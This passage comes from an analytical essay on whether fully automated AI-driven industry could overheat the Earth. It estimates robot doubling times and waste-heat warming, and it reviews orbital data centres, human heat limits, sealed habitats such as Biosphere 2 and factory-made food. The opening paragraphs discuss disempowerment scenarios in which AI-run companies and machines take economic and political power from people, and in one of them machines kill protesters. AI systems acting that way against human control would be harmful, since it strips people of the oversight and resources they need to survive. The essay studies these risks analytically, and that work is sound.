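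The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who ask whether people would notice and coordinate. They answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, so people would lose political power as they lost economic power. The historical examples are also inconclusive, since machine-breaking had little lasting effect. Jedlička accepts that authorities might crush a revolt and end up stronger, and that decline could continue for a long time before any revolt began. The critique makes a steady decline into helplessness seem less likely, but it doesn't show that resistance would succeed. A violent struggle could also destroy the power stations and farms that people needed for adaptation.

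Whether resistance succeeds depends largely on when it begins. In the scenario by Critch and Tsimerman, robots gain legal rights in more and more countries, take nearly all the jobs and become most of the world's consumers. People then become a minority of the electorate. Landowners begin covering farmland with solar panels only after this. The hungry protest, but they have no money or votes to bargain with, and machines kill those who turn to violence. If the farms had begun to disappear while people still made up the whole electorate, they could have voted to protect them. The scenario also requires those voters, or their governments, to give machines political rights, which nothing forces them to do.

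To show that AI tools would not be enough, pessimists therefore need to show that people would lose control of resources before they could protect themselves. This loss could come even after the first shelter opens, because shelters need power and repairs for as long as anyone lives in them. A community could finish building its shelters in time and still die if it later lost the resources to run them.

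## How fast automated industry could change the planet

How much time people would have to protect themselves depends on how quickly automated industry could grow and how much growth the planet could absorb. Nobody has seen an economy run without human workers, so researchers estimate how fast one could grow by starting from what machines cost and produce now and asking what would change if machines did all the work.

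### Robots that build robots

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), from the AI research group Forethought, which studies the consequences of advanced AI, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar use two methods to estimate that self-replicating robots could double in number in about a year. Machines in many factories would make parts for other machines, and together they could make everything in the system, though no single robot would copy itself. Davidson and Hadshar assume today's physical technology, plus cheap and plentiful AI that controls robots as well as people control their own bodies.

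The first method compares what factories produce in a year with what the factories are worth. If a $1 billion factory turned out $1 billion of new machinery a year, it could reproduce itself in a year. In 2022 American manufacturers added about $2.6 trillion of value using about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment, which implies a doubling time of two years. Accounting for the cost of labour, very roughly half the total, would lengthen that time, but running automated factories day and night would shorten it, and Davidson and Hadshar expect the second effect to be larger. Better management by AI might then cut the time by a factor of two to four, to a year or less.

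The second method estimates the doubling time from how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot could work three times the hours and, with good direction, be twice as productive per hour, so its work would be worth $240,000 a year. At a price of $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months. But the price would be that low only if each factory spread its own cost over many years of production. If the number of robots doubled every year, a factory that normally recovers its cost over ten years would have to do so in one. Factories would also cost far more to build in weeks than in a year or two. These corrections lengthen the doubling time to between one and two years, and savings on human designers and managers bring it back to about one year.

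Davidson and Hadshar trust their second method less than their first, and they call their work a "rough research note". Their main text gives a doubling time of about a year, but their appendix ends by suggesting "a few years". Binder's estimate of yearly doubling doesn't independently confirm theirs, because they credit Binder with helping to suggest their first method. Both methods use today's prices, but if demand for copper rose as fast as the number of factories, copper would become expensive and growth would slow. Davidson and Hadshar guess that materials won't hold industry back, since past economies found substitutes and better ways to mine. However, those economies grew by a few per cent a year and had decades to adjust.

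Growth could also accelerate, because machines become cheaper as people make more of them. Davidson and Hadshar expect the number of robots to double between one and five times before its growth rate doubles. Suppose the number starts by doubling once a year, and the growth rate doubles after every three doublings. The first three doublings take three years, the next three take 18 months, and the three after that take nine months. Ten doublings would then take a little over five years instead of ten. They look to biology for an upper limit on the growth rate, where fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks.

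Shulman expects faster growth still. He told Wiblin and Harris that the supply of solar energy might eventually double every month. In a sunny desert, the best panels already return the energy used to make them in about eight months, and he thinks a further tenfold improvement is physically possible. He accepts that rapid expansion lengthens this time, because a solar factory also takes energy to build and would have less time to return it. Wiblin objected that large, complicated organisms double more slowly than simple ones, so a complicated economy might need years. Shulman replied that food often limits animals in the wild, and that farm chickens with unlimited feed grow very large in six weeks. His example shows that abundant energy speeds up growth, but an economy, unlike a farm chicken, has to build its own energy supply.

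Even Shulman hopes that governments would choose slower growth than the maximum possible, such as industry doubling every year instead of every month. A doubling time of one year is a reasonable middle estimate for fully automated industry, but the true figure could easily be several times shorter or longer.

### From energy to heat

Waste heat is the easiest form of damage to calculate, because it depends almost entirely on how much energy industry uses. Humanity now uses about 20 terawatts, or 2 × 10^13 watts. Spread over the Earth's surface area of 5.1 × 10^14 square metres, that is about 0.04 watts per square metre. A hundredfold rise in energy use would bring it to 4 watts per square metre, about the same forcing as doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. The usual estimate is that such a doubling would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. A further tenfold rise would bring waste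 heat to 40 watts per square metre, far beyond anything people have experienced.

Balbi and Lingam use a simple formula for the warming. The planet absorbs about 238 watts per square metre of sunlight, and a warmer surface radiates more heat, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature. If Q is the waste heat in watts per square metre and the surface starts at 288 kelvin (15 °C), then:

warming = 288 × [(1 + Q/238)^(1/4) − 1]

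For 4 watts per square metre, the formula gives 1.2 °C of warming. This is lower than the 3 °C for doubled carbon dioxide because the formula keeps the atmosphere fixed, whereas warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. Balbi and Lingam say their results are probably underestimates for reasons like this. The table gives both the formula's result and a higher one that scales up the 3 °C in proportion to the heating.

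| Energy use compared with today | Waste heat (watts per square metre) | Eventual warming, formula | Eventual warming, with feedbacks | Time at 2.5% growth a year | Time at yearly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 0.4 | 0.1 °C | 0.3 °C | 93 years | 3.3 years |
| 100 times | 4 | 1.2 °C | 3 °C | 187 years | 6.6 years |
| 1,000 times | 40 | 11 °C | 30 °C | 280 years | 10 years |

Proportional scaling is unreliable for warming as high as 30 °C, but much less warming would put people in serious trouble. Balbi and Lingam take three danger points from earlier research. Rapid warming of about 6 °C might be enough to cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity. Warming of about 12 °C could make large parts of the Earth too hot for humans and most other mammals. With about 42 °C of warming, the planet would begin to lose its oceans.

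Suppose people notice the problem once waste heat has added 1 °C. Warming is roughly proportional to waste heat, so going from 1 °C to 12 °C takes about a twelvefold increase in energy use, or between three and four doublings. People would have a century to respond if energy use grew by 2.5 per cent a year, but about three and a half years if it doubled every year. Stronger or weaker feedbacks would change when warming reached 1 °C and 12 °C, but the time between them would stay much the same.

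The oceans would delay the warming. They absorb about 90 per cent of the planet's excess heat, according to *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm*, a 2026 paper on the limits of economic growth. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II*, give 4.76 × 10^23 joules as the heat needed to warm the planet by 1 °C. After ten yearly doublings, industry would have released about twice that much, warming the planet by only about 2 °C. Two years later, the warming would reach nearly 8 °C, and it would pass 12 °C during the following year.

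On these figures, warming would reach a noticeable 1 °C in about the ninth year instead of the fifth, and a lethal 12 °C in the thirteenth instead of the ninth. The oceans would delay both by about four years but would not lengthen the time between them. The delay may be even shorter, because the heat capacity is estimated from decades of slow warming, and sudden heat would have less time to sink into deep water. Land, where people live, also warms faster than the sea.

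These times are counted from the point when automated industry uses as much energy as the whole world does today. If it started at a thousandth of that, it would need ten yearly doublings to get there, and for most of that decade it would hardly show in world energy statistics. The calculation also assumes that energy use grows as fast as industry. Greater efficiency could slow the growth in energy use, but at yearly doubling, an economy that needed only a tenth as much energy for the same output would reach each level of energy use only 3.3 years later.

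### Where the energy would come from

Most energy sources could not support growth on this scale. At a hundred times today's energy use, the uranium listed in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) would last about a month, though reactors that breed new fuel could make it last much longer. All the coal, oil and gas would last about ten years. By the paper's estimate, the deuterium in seawater, which fusion plants could burn, holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all of these together. Producing lethal waste heat would therefore probably require either breeder reactors on an enormous scale or fusion, from which no company yet sells electricity.

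An economy that burned fossil fuels instead would run into the greenhouse effect first. *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered* (Naudé, 2026) cites an estimate that burning all fossil fuels would release at least 5 trillion tonnes of carbon, raise atmospheric carbon dioxide from about 425 to around 2,000 parts per million, and warm the planet by 4 to 10 °C. If emissions doubled every year from today's level, industry would release that much carbon in a little over eight years. This is close to a worst case, because mining would have to expand as fast as the factories did.

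Solar panels add heat to the planet only by absorbing light that the ground would otherwise have reflected. Balbi and Lingam calculate that perfect panels would add at most about 30 per cent as much heat as nuclear or fossil plants supplying the same energy. Real panels turn only about a fifth of the light into electricity, so they need five times the area of perfect ones. On ground that reflects 30 per cent of sunlight, they would add about 1.5 joules of heat for each joule of electricity, compared with about three for an ordinary nuclear plant. Over dark ocean water, they would add almost no heat.

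*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, Part I (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) calls solar and wind power thermally safe. That is roughly right for solar panels at sea, but it understates the warming from panels on pale desert.

A solar economy would also run short of sunlight. A thousand times today's energy use is about 10 per cent of all the sunlight reaching the top of the atmosphere, which was Shulman's upper figure for what people could collect. Davidson and Hadshar write that world energy use has room to grow between a thousandfold and ten-thousandfold. Machines might have room for that much growth, but people would have it only if most of the power came from the sun and most of the panels floated on the sea.

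### Published dates for the heat limit

Several researchers have calculated how soon waste heat would make the planet uninhabitable, and their answers range from a few decades to a thousand years. They use nearly the same physics, so their answers differ mainly because they assume different growth rates.

Balbi and Lingam find that waste heat from energy use growing at about 1 per cent a year would end habitable conditions within roughly 1,000 years of the start of industrial growth. Starting from today's energy use, their formula gives 6 °C of warming after about 630 years of 1 per cent growth, or after nine years if energy use doubles every year. For the United States and western Europe in 2100, the formula gave 0.36 °C of warming from waste heat and a climate simulation gave 0.44 to 0.54 °C, which supports their view that the formula tends to underestimate warming.

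Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the Earth's surface would reach 100 °C in 67 years if energy use grew by 15 per cent a year. They take the 15 per cent from the recent growth of data centres, but apply it to all the energy people use. Data centres used about 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity in 2024, or roughly 0.3 per cent of its total energy. If data centres alone grew at that rate, the surface would take about 40 years longer to reach 100 °C, or more than a century in total. Smith works for Blue Origin, a company that builds rockets, and the paper describes collecting solar power in space as the obvious next step.

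According to *The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about Nachtrieb and Smith's paper, 67 years is an upper bound on how long people could survive, because they would die before the surface reached 100 °C. This assumes that energy use grows by 15 per cent a year. If growth slows, the date will be later. Nachtrieb and Smith say that expensive electricity and more efficient computers could slow growth.

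Naudé gives the shortest time. He assumes that an AI far more capable than people would raise economic growth to 35 per cent a year, and calculates that the oceans would boil about 30 years after its invention. This assumes that energy use grows nine-tenths as fast as the economy, or 31.5 per cent a year. He also gives a figure of about 26 years, because in one step he mistakenly divides by 35 per cent instead. At 2.3 per cent growth, he puts the same limit about 400 years away. He also notes that the Earth would become too hot for people long before the oceans boiled. If energy use grew by 31.5 per cent a year, it would be a hundred times today's after about 15 years and a thousand times after 22.

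These researchers assume a growth rate for an automated economy, rather than predicting one, and calculate what follows. Naudé estimates that reaching 100 °C would take about 12,000 times today's energy use, while Nachtrieb and Smith estimate about 22,000 times. If energy use doubled every year, it would reach the higher level less than a year after the lower one. A small error in the growth rate would therefore change the timing much more than a large error in the limit.

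### A threshold within 6.5 years

Zhu and Zhu give a far more urgent warning in their second paper. They claim that the planet will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years even if its energy imbalance stays at today's level, and that ecological collapse will follow. They argue that AI could shorten this to four or five years.

One estimate of when the world will reach the Paris agreement's 1.5 °C limit is based on the assumption that 0.3 °C of warming remains. Multiplying this by the heat capacity used in the estimate gives 1.42 × 10^23 joules. The Earth now absorbs 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates, which adds 2.19 × 10^22 joules a year. At that rate, the remaining warming would take 6.5 years.

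The date is reasonable for crossing 1.5 °C, though partly by luck, because two errors nearly cancel. The method behind it implies warming of 0.46 °C per decade, much faster than the 0.27 °C that Forster and colleagues report. It also overestimates how much warming is left before 1.5 °C. Forster and colleagues put warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, which leaves 0.13 °C, or about five years at the observed rate.

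Zhu and Zhu are wrong to conclude from their calculation that the world's ecosystems would collapse together when warming reaches 1.5 °C, though some ice sheets and reefs may pass a point of no return near that temperature. Governments chose 1.5 °C as a target because damage and risk increase as the planet warms. *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* repeats the 6.5-year figure without adding evidence for such a collapse.

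AI's heat has almost no effect on when the threshold is reached. Nearly all of Earth's energy imbalance is heat from the sun that greenhouse gases stop from escaping, although Zhu and Zhu describe all of it as waste heat. The heat from all human energy use is about 3 per cent of the imbalance, and the heat from data centres is less than a hundredth of 1 per cent. To bring the threshold forward to four and a half or five years, AI would have to add an average of 200 to 300 terawatts over that time, which is 10 to 15 times humanity's current energy use. Zhu and Zhu acknowledge that AI's direct heat is minor today, and they list the time it takes to build power plants and factories as a constraint.

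### What is growing now

Computing power is growing very rapidly, while energy use and the number of robots are growing much more slowly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. Electricity use grows more slowly because newer chips do more work with each watt. Nachtrieb and Smith report 15 per cent annual growth in the power that data centres use, a rate that doubles it in a little under five years. The number of robots took six years to double, according to Davidson and Hadshar. Total energy use has grown by about 2 per cent a year since 1964, so it takes more than 30 years to double.

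Heat depends on total energy use, the slowest of the four. Epoch AI's September 2026 ranking put the largest operating AI data centre, Colossus 2, at an estimated 946 megawatts, or about 1/21,000 of the world's energy use. Raising the world's energy use a hundredfold would require the equivalent of about two million such data centres.

Humanoid robots are even further from having a large effect. As of 2025, companies had made fewer than 100,000 in total, by Davidson and Hadshar's count, and many were small machines built to entertain visitors or keep people company. If their number doubled every year, it would pass a billion after about 13 years. The early doublings might come faster, because other machines can do physical work and car factories could switch to making robots.

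The growth of AI chips is therefore weak evidence that the planet will soon overheat, but it does matter for how people could prepare. Davidson and Hadshar expect AI to automate thinking before it automates physical work. If they are right, people might have very capable AI for some years before industry began to double quickly. People could use those years to prepare if they believed that fast growth was coming, even though robots were still rare and world energy use was rising by 2 per cent a year.

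### Moving industry off the planet

Shulman's proposal to move industry into space would get around the heat limit only if the factories and computers moved along with the power plants. If satellites beamed electricity down to factories on the ground, that energy would still end up as heat on Earth.

Companies have made a small start on putting data centres in orbit. Starcloud, an American start-up, launched a 60-kilogram satellite carrying a single Nvidia AI chip in late 2025, according to Scientific American. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* describes a larger Chinese effort, with 12 working satellites that have run one of Alibaba's AI models in orbit. In early 2026 SpaceX asked American regulators for permission to operate up to a million data-centre satellites, but Fierce Network's *Space data centers* reports no target date for launching them. Google plans to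 launch two prototypes by early 2027. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, expects orbital data centres to seem fairly normal in "a decade or so", according to Quartz (2026).

Cooling data centres in orbit is difficult because space has no air or water to carry heat away. In the first part of their work, Zhu and Zhu favour moving computing into orbit but say that large data centres would need several square kilometres of radiating fins. A surface at 27 °C sheds about 460 watts per square metre from each side, so a data centre the size of Colossus 2 would need about a square kilometre of two-sided panel. Each launch also releases heat on Earth, and a satellite has to run long enough to make up for it. In their second paper, Zhu and Zhu conclude that these difficulties rule out orbit as a large-scale remedy. That seems too strong if robots build the rockets and radiators, but it fairly describes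 today's costs. Scientific American reports that launch prices must fall substantially before orbital data centres can compete, and that some experts expect the orbital centres to do more environmental harm than those on the ground.

Moving industry to space would protect people only if industrial growth on Earth stopped or became very slow. If nine-tenths of all industry moved to space and the remaining tenth kept doubling every year, industry on Earth would be back to its old size in 3.3 years.

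Companies would have little reason to stop the heating themselves, since one that moved to orbit would pay for the launches while everyone shared the benefit. Sunlight and space for panels would eventually become scarce on Earth, which would push industry outwards. With solar power, however, that would happen only at several hundred to a thousand times today's energy use, when the planet could already be too hot. With fusion, the shortage might never occur.

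The best reason for optimism is that rockets would need to carry only the first machines to space, and those could make more from material on the Moon or asteroids. Shulman points out that machines doubling 12 times in a year would increase 4,096-fold. At one doubling a year, though, an off-world industry that began at a millionth of the size of today's economy would need about 20 years to match it. Industry growing at the same rate on Earth would pass a hundred times today's energy use in under seven years. For industry to move to space in time, governments would have to hold back growth on Earth for more than a decade while industry in space caught up, or someone would have to start building there long before the heat became a problem.

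## Shelter, air and food in a damaged environment

If industry on Earth kept growing while factories in space caught up, people would need protection from the environmental damage. They can't live without a tolerable temperature, breathable air, clean water and food, but they wouldn't have to produce all four artificially everywhere. In a region that was only too hot, people could live in cooled rooms and breathe outside air. If the air were poisonous, they would need filters too. They would need sealed habitats that make their own air only if filters couldn't clean the outside air or it had lost its oxygen. Loss of oxygen is the least likely of these, because the atmosphere holds so much of it.

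### How much heat people can survive

A resting body produces about 100 watts of heat. When the air is hotter than the skin, the body can shed that heat only by evaporating sweat, and humid air slows evaporation. Researchers therefore often describe dangerous heat by its wet-bulb temperature, the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. The best-known limit for survival, based on theory, is six hours at a wet-bulb temperature of 35 °C. *Homeothermy, microclimate and heat tolerance* reports that people doing light activity in climate chambers can begin to overheat at wet-bulb temperatures of about 30 to 31 °C. The two figures are compatible because a person may survive for hours after starting to overheat.

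*How hot is too hot for people?* (Filingeri and Koch Esteves, 2025) brings together heat limits for several levels of activity. The table gives these limits as ordinary air temperatures, indoors or in shade, at 50 per cent humidity and with almost no breeze.

| What a healthy person can do | Young adult | Aged 65 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Light housework for hours | up to 36.5 °C | up to 32.5 °C |
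| Minimal activity with a stable body temperature | up to 39.5 °C | up to 36.7 °C |
| Survive three to six hours sitting still | up to 43.3 °C | up to 42.5 °C |

The middle row comes from experiments. The other two come from a model that treats a body temperature of 43 °C as fatal, because nobody can test survival directly. Sick people would probably reach their limits sooner. The gap between the first and last rows matters because people who can survive an afternoon only by sitting still can't do physical work, such as repairing a pump.

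Dry air helps less than the 35 °C rule implies. By that rule, an older person could endure six hours at more than 60 °C in 10 per cent humidity. *A physiological approach for assessing human survivability and liveability to heat* puts that limit at 46.4 °C. In a simulation in *Validation of livability environmental limits to heat and humidity*, nobody could keep a safe body temperature for six hours at 50 °C or above, whatever the humidity, even with minimal activity.

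In an early climate model, wet-bulb temperatures passed 35 °C every year only once the world had warmed by 5 to 7 °C. In later models, this could happen in the Persian Gulf and South Asia after 3 to 4 °C of warming, according to *Observational and model evidence together support wide-spread exposure to noncompensable heat*. Deadly heat would therefore reach some very crowded regions long before the 12 °C of warming that could make large parts of the Earth too hot for people.

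Protecting people from heat alone takes fairly little energy. Suppose an air conditioner has to remove 1,000 watts of heat for each person, including what leaks in through the walls, and moves three watts of heat for each watt of electricity. Cooling eight billion people would then take about 2.7 terawatts, or roughly an eighth of the energy humanity uses now. Desalinating seawater uses about 3 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre, so 100 litres a day for everyone would need only about 0.1 terawatts. But the cooling would have to be very reliable, because on the worst days people could die within hours of a power cut once their rooms had warmed up.

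### Living in sealed habitats

Researchers have built only a few sealed habitats that use plants to recycle air, water and food for people. Three of them show what works and what goes wrong.

| | BIOS-3 (Siberia) | Biosphere 2 (Arizona) | Lunar Palace 1 (Beijing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People inside | 2 or 3 | 8 | 4 |
| Longest closed run | 6 months | 2 years | 370 days, with two crew changes |
| Area for crops | 63 m² | 2,000 m² | 120 m² |
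| Food grown inside | more than half | about 80% | all the plant food and some animal protein |
| Oxygen | all recycled | fell to dangerous levels | all recycled |

BIOS-3 grew out of experiments with algae. Gitelson and Lisovsky (2008) report in *Creation of Closed Ecological Life Support Systems* that 17 litres of algae, spread thinly under 8 square metres of light, produced enough oxygen for one person. But algae could supply only 5 to 10 per cent of the diet, because they contain too much protein and too little carbohydrate. The team therefore built a 315-cubic-metre steel box and grew wheat, vegetables and chufa, an edible tuber, under powerful lamps. Plants and a hot catalytic filter kept the air clean, and doctors found no lasting harm to the crews.

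Gitelson and Lisovsky say that BIOS-3 regenerated 93 per cent of its crew's food, but other accounts from the same laboratory claim less. *Human Functions in a Biological Life Support System* (Gitelson and Okladnikov, 1997) specifies that the figure covers only the plant part of the diet. *Closed Life Support Systems* (Gitelzon, Degermendzhi and Tikhomirov) puts the share of all food at more than 50 per cent.

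Biosphere 2 was far larger, with a rainforest, a small ocean and a farm under 1.27 hectares of glass. Its farm kept eight people alive from 1991 to 1993. Silverstone and Nelson (1996) report in *Food Production and Nutrition in Biosphere 2* that the crew averaged 2,200 kilocalories a day and lost 10 to 20 per cent of their weight. Farming, cooking and other food work took about 45 per cent of their time. Microscopic mites ruined potatoes and beans, and the predatory mites the crew introduced to eat the pests died back. The glass and its frame blocked more than half the sunlight during two unusually cloudy winters.

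The air was a more dangerous problem. Dempster (2008) reports in *Tightly closed ecological systems reveal atmospheric subtleties* that oxygen fell from 20.9 to 14.4 per cent over 475 days. Microbes in the rich soil used oxygen faster than the plants replaced it. Bare concrete absorbed much of the carbon dioxide the microbes gave off, which the plants would otherwise have taken up, releasing oxygen. Managers eventually pumped oxygen in. Dempster calculates that nobody would have noticed the decline if the building had exchanged even 1 per cent of its air with the outside each day. People in a hotter world could therefore avoid this problem by letting in outside air, as long as it was still breathable.

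Lunar Palace 1 had much steadier air. In a 370-day test, two crews of four took turns inside and recycled 98.2 per cent of the materials they needed to live, including all their oxygen and water (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *A case for supporting human long-term survival on the moon*). They fed straw and leaves to mealworms, which they ate for protein. But when the second crew moved in, carbon dioxide built up for weeks, partly because its members produced about 10 per cent more of it than the first crew. In an earlier 105-day test, 69 square metres of plants could absorb carbon dioxide as fast as one man and two women produced it, but not as fast as three men did (*Review of carbon dioxide removal and recycling in space*).

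In *Establishment of a closed artificial ecosystem to ensure human long-term survival*, Fu, Yi and colleagues (2021) cut the power to their closed ecosystem for two, three and four hours. Carbon dioxide rose by 250 to 310 parts per million each hour while the plants were in the dark, then returned to normal within a day of the power coming back. At that rate, carbon dioxide starting at 600 parts per million would have passed NASA's limit for the International Space Station in 15 to 19 hours.

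All three habitats drew their power from outside. Biosphere 2 also received hot and cold water through sealed pipes from a separate energy centre. The crews were small, healthy and carefully supervised, and no run lasted longer than two years. These experiments are good evidence that people can live on recycled air and water for a year or so, but weak evidence that a town could do it for generations.

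Few organisations are working to extend the record. *Critical investments in bioregenerative life support systems for bioastronautics* (Porterfield, Tulodziecki and colleagues, 2025) reports that NASA cancelled and demolished its test habitat after 2004, and that the United States still plans to resupply its astronauts with food and other materials. China is the only country they found with an official programme to build complete closed habitats. In a separate Chinese test, described in *Multi-System Adaptation to Confinement During the 180-Day Controlled Ecological Life Support System*, four people lived in a closed habitat for 180 days and grew about 70 per cent of their food.

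### What refuges can and cannot do

Writers on global catastrophes have mostly considered refuges for temporary use. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) describes building a refuge as a bet that the people inside will survive a disaster and then help civilisation recover when others can't. He concludes that refuges would do little against long-lasting environmental damage, including climate change, and that a hostile AI could probably destroy them easily.

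His argument about the environment applies to shelters that rely on a stockpile. If the air outside stayed deadly for centuries, the food would run out long before anyone could leave. A settlement that produced its own food could last longer, but it would be a permanent home and would need energy and equipment indefinitely.

Switzerland is the best example of a country that has tried to shelter everyone. By one count Beckstead cites, its bunkers had room for the whole population of 7.6 million and about a million more. A 1978 law required builders of new homes to include a fallout shelter or pay a fee. The bunkers held enough food for four and a half months. A determined government can therefore build shelter for millions of people, at least for a short emergency. Private shelters serve far fewer people. One American builder estimated that 10,000 people had access to its shelters, which could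 support them for six months to five years.

Nuclear submarines already carry more than 100 people each and can stay underwater for over 90 days. They make their own power, air and water, so they return for food and repairs. *Islands as refuges for surviving* counts converted submarines among the most cost-effective refuges. On land, an underground refuge also has to get rid of its heat, and *Isolated Refuges for Surviving Global Catastrophes* suggests pipe networks and sites near running groundwater or ice. Both methods would work less well if the planet were heating up.

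Some advocates of refuges think that as few as 100 people could keep humanity going, because groups of about that size first settled the Americas and Polynesia. But those settlers could hunt, fish and drink from streams. Robin Hanson, an economist who favours refuges, accepts that 100 people couldn't sustain an industrial society and perhaps not even a farming one. That would be fatal in a sealed habitat, where people would need industrial products to breathe. To live there independently, a group would have to include all the people or machines needed to make pumps, lamps and electronics.

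### Food without farmland

People who had lost their fields could grow crops indoors or make food in factories. Much of the research on such foods comes from ALLFED, the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters, which studies how to feed everyone if ordinary farming fails. Its usual example is a nuclear war or volcanic eruption that fills the sky with dust and causes years of cold. Crops that tolerate cold would be little use on an overheated planet, but factory-made food would be useful in either case.

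Microbial protein is one of the most developed options. Certain bacteria feed on methane, the main component of natural gas, and manufacturers can dry them into a protein-rich powder. *Methane Single Cell Protein* estimates that factories could meet the world's protein needs in 2.5 to 4.5 years, at a retail price of $3 to $5 per kilogram of dry product. Most of the gas could come from wells where companies now burn it off, release it or pump it back underground.

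That is fast for a new food industry, but it may not be fast enough. If industry doubled every year and people started building only when the warming became obvious, they would have about three and a half years before the heat became lethal, and might only just finish the protein factories in time. They would also need other sources of food energy, since protein provides only about a tenth of what people need.

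Bacteria alone couldn't fill the gap. Gitelson and Lisovsky calculate that 300 to 400 grams of dried algae a day would provide enough of every essential amino acid, but also 150 to 200 grams of protein, far more than people need, and too much nucleic acid. They say bacteria grown on hydrogen give similar products. People would need to eat such foods with plenty of carbohydrate and fat.

Factories could make some of those as well. *Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*, a study of how New Zealand could feed itself in a nuclear winter, includes several options, one of which is using paper mills and breweries to turn wood, leaves and straw into sugar. The study adds that if people refused to eat protein made from gas, farmers could feed it to chickens and collect the eggs. The sugar factories would still need a steady supply of plants, but synthetic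 fat can be made from any source of carbon and hydrogen. German chemists made edible fat from coal during the Second World War.

Seaweed needs no farmland or fresh water, and people could expand seaweed farms quickly with little more than ropes and boats. It contains too much iodine to be a staple, though animals could eat some of it. Seaweed would also be among the first foods to fail if the sea became too warm or polluted, so it would be more useful if people lost farmland than if they lost a livable climate.

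Indoor crops could provide the most normal diet. Gitelson and Lisovsky needed about 30 square metres of brightly lit plants to grow the vegetable part of one person's diet. Lunar Palace 1 had the same area per person, and *Supplementing Closed Ecological Life Support Systems with In-Situ Resources on the Moon* describes a greenhouse design with 29 square metres for each of 18 astronauts. At 30 square metres each, eight billion people would need 240,000 square kilometres of crops, about the area of the United Kingdom, though growers could stack the crops in layers.

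Sunlit greenhouses would save the electricity but need far more land. Biosphere 2 used 250 square metres per person and still produced a fifth less food than its crew needed. At that rate, greenhouses for everyone on Earth would cover 2 million square kilometres, about the area of Mexico. The harvest depended heavily on light. The brightest of three wheat crops received three times as much light in total as the darkest and yielded six times as much. People who had lost their farmland to solar panels might find it just as hard to get land for greenhouses, because greenhouses and panels would need the same sunny ground.

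### The energy to feed eight billion people

A person needs about 2,500 kilocalories of food a day, or 120 watts. Dividing 120 watts by the share of electricity that ends up as food energy gives the electrical power needed to feed someone without sunlight.

The BIOS-3 harvests give one estimate of that share for indoor crops. Growers measure light in micromoles, a count of its particles, and good modern LED lamps produce about 3 micromoles for each joule of electricity. If the BIOS-3 plants had grown under such lamps, at the same brightness and around the clock, the sum would be:

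- light: 39.4 m² × 950 micromoles per m² per second ≈ 37,400 micromoles per second
- electricity: 37,400 ÷ 3 ≈ 12,500 watts
- food: 681 grams of dry food a day × 17 kilojoules per gram ≈ 134 watts
- efficiency: 134 ÷ 12,500 ≈ 1.1%

The original xenon lamps would have used about 18 times as much electricity as LEDs, so LEDs alone have greatly improved the prospects for indoor farming.

Lunar Palace 1 suggests a higher figure. Fu and colleagues lit some of its plants continuously and others for 12 hours a day. If each group covered half the area and received light in the middle of its reported range, LEDs would need about 16 kilowatts to feed four people, an efficiency of 3 per cent. This is probably optimistic, because it assumes the crops supplied all the crew's food energy. Neither estimate includes electricity for pumps and cooling.

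Bacteria fed on hydrogen do much better because they don't need light. Making a kilogram of hydrogen from water takes about 50 kilowatt-hours of electricity, or 180 megajoules. Bacteria can turn it into roughly 2 kilograms of dry food containing 34 megajoules, which is 19 per cent of the electrical energy used. Drying the product and supplying carbon dioxide and ammonia would lower this to perhaps 15 per cent. These are round figures for existing equipment, not measurements from a large food factory.

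| Way of making food | Electricity that becomes food | Power per person | Power for 8 billion people | Compared with world energy use (20 terawatts) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor crops, from BIOS-3 | 1.1% | 11 kilowatts | 87 terawatts | 4.4 times |
| Indoor crops, from Lunar Palace 1 | 3% | 4 kilowatts | 32 terawatts | 1.6 times |
| Bacteria fed on hydrogen | 15% | 0.8 kilowatts | 6.4 terawatts | about a third |

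Nobody could live on bacteria alone. If bacteria supplied a fifth of the food energy and indoor crops the rest, feeding everyone would take 27 to 71 terawatts. Factory-made fats and sugars might lower this considerably if making them were nearly as efficient as growing bacteria.

Today's economy couldn't feed everyone this way. The world produces only about 3.5 terawatts of electricity, and even growing the bacteria would take nearly twice that. But an automated economy large enough to overheat the planet would also have enough energy to feed its people. If it used 100 times today's energy, the mixed diet would take 1.4 to 3.6 per cent of the total. Growing this food would release at most about 0.14 watts of waste heat per square metre, a small fraction of what industry would already be releasing. People would still have to obtain their share of the energy and build the farms in time.

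### Thousands of people or billions

Protecting a few thousand people would be far easier. Growing crops indoors takes 4 to 11 kilowatts per person, so feeding 10,000 people would take 40 to 110 megawatts, which a single small nuclear plant could supply. The electricity that the Colossus 2 data centre uses today could grow food for between 86,000 and about 240,000 people. A wealthy state or company could build a settlement for 10,000 people with existing technology.

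Sheltering everyone would mean repeating that hundreds of thousands of times. Biosphere 2 cost roughly $200 million to build, or $25 million per resident. At that price, housing eight billion people would take almost two thousand years of the world's present economic output. This overstates the cost, because Biosphere 2 was a unique experiment that included a rainforest and an ocean, and most people would need much less than a sealed habitat. The BIOS-3 laboratory also designed a partly closed Arctic house that would use 12 kilowatts to provide a family of five to seven with heat, light and fresh vegetables, though the family would still get its staple foods from elsewhere. That is about 2 kilowatts per person, or 16 terawatts for everyone.

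Mass production could make shelters much cheaper, and capable AI might speed up their design and construction. Repairs would still be a problem. Gitelson and Lisovsky say that in many years of experiments, every failure in their closed systems came from the equipment, not the living things. Algae can regrow from a single surviving cell, but someone has to replace a broken pump. They concluded that machinery would limit how long a sealed habitat could last.

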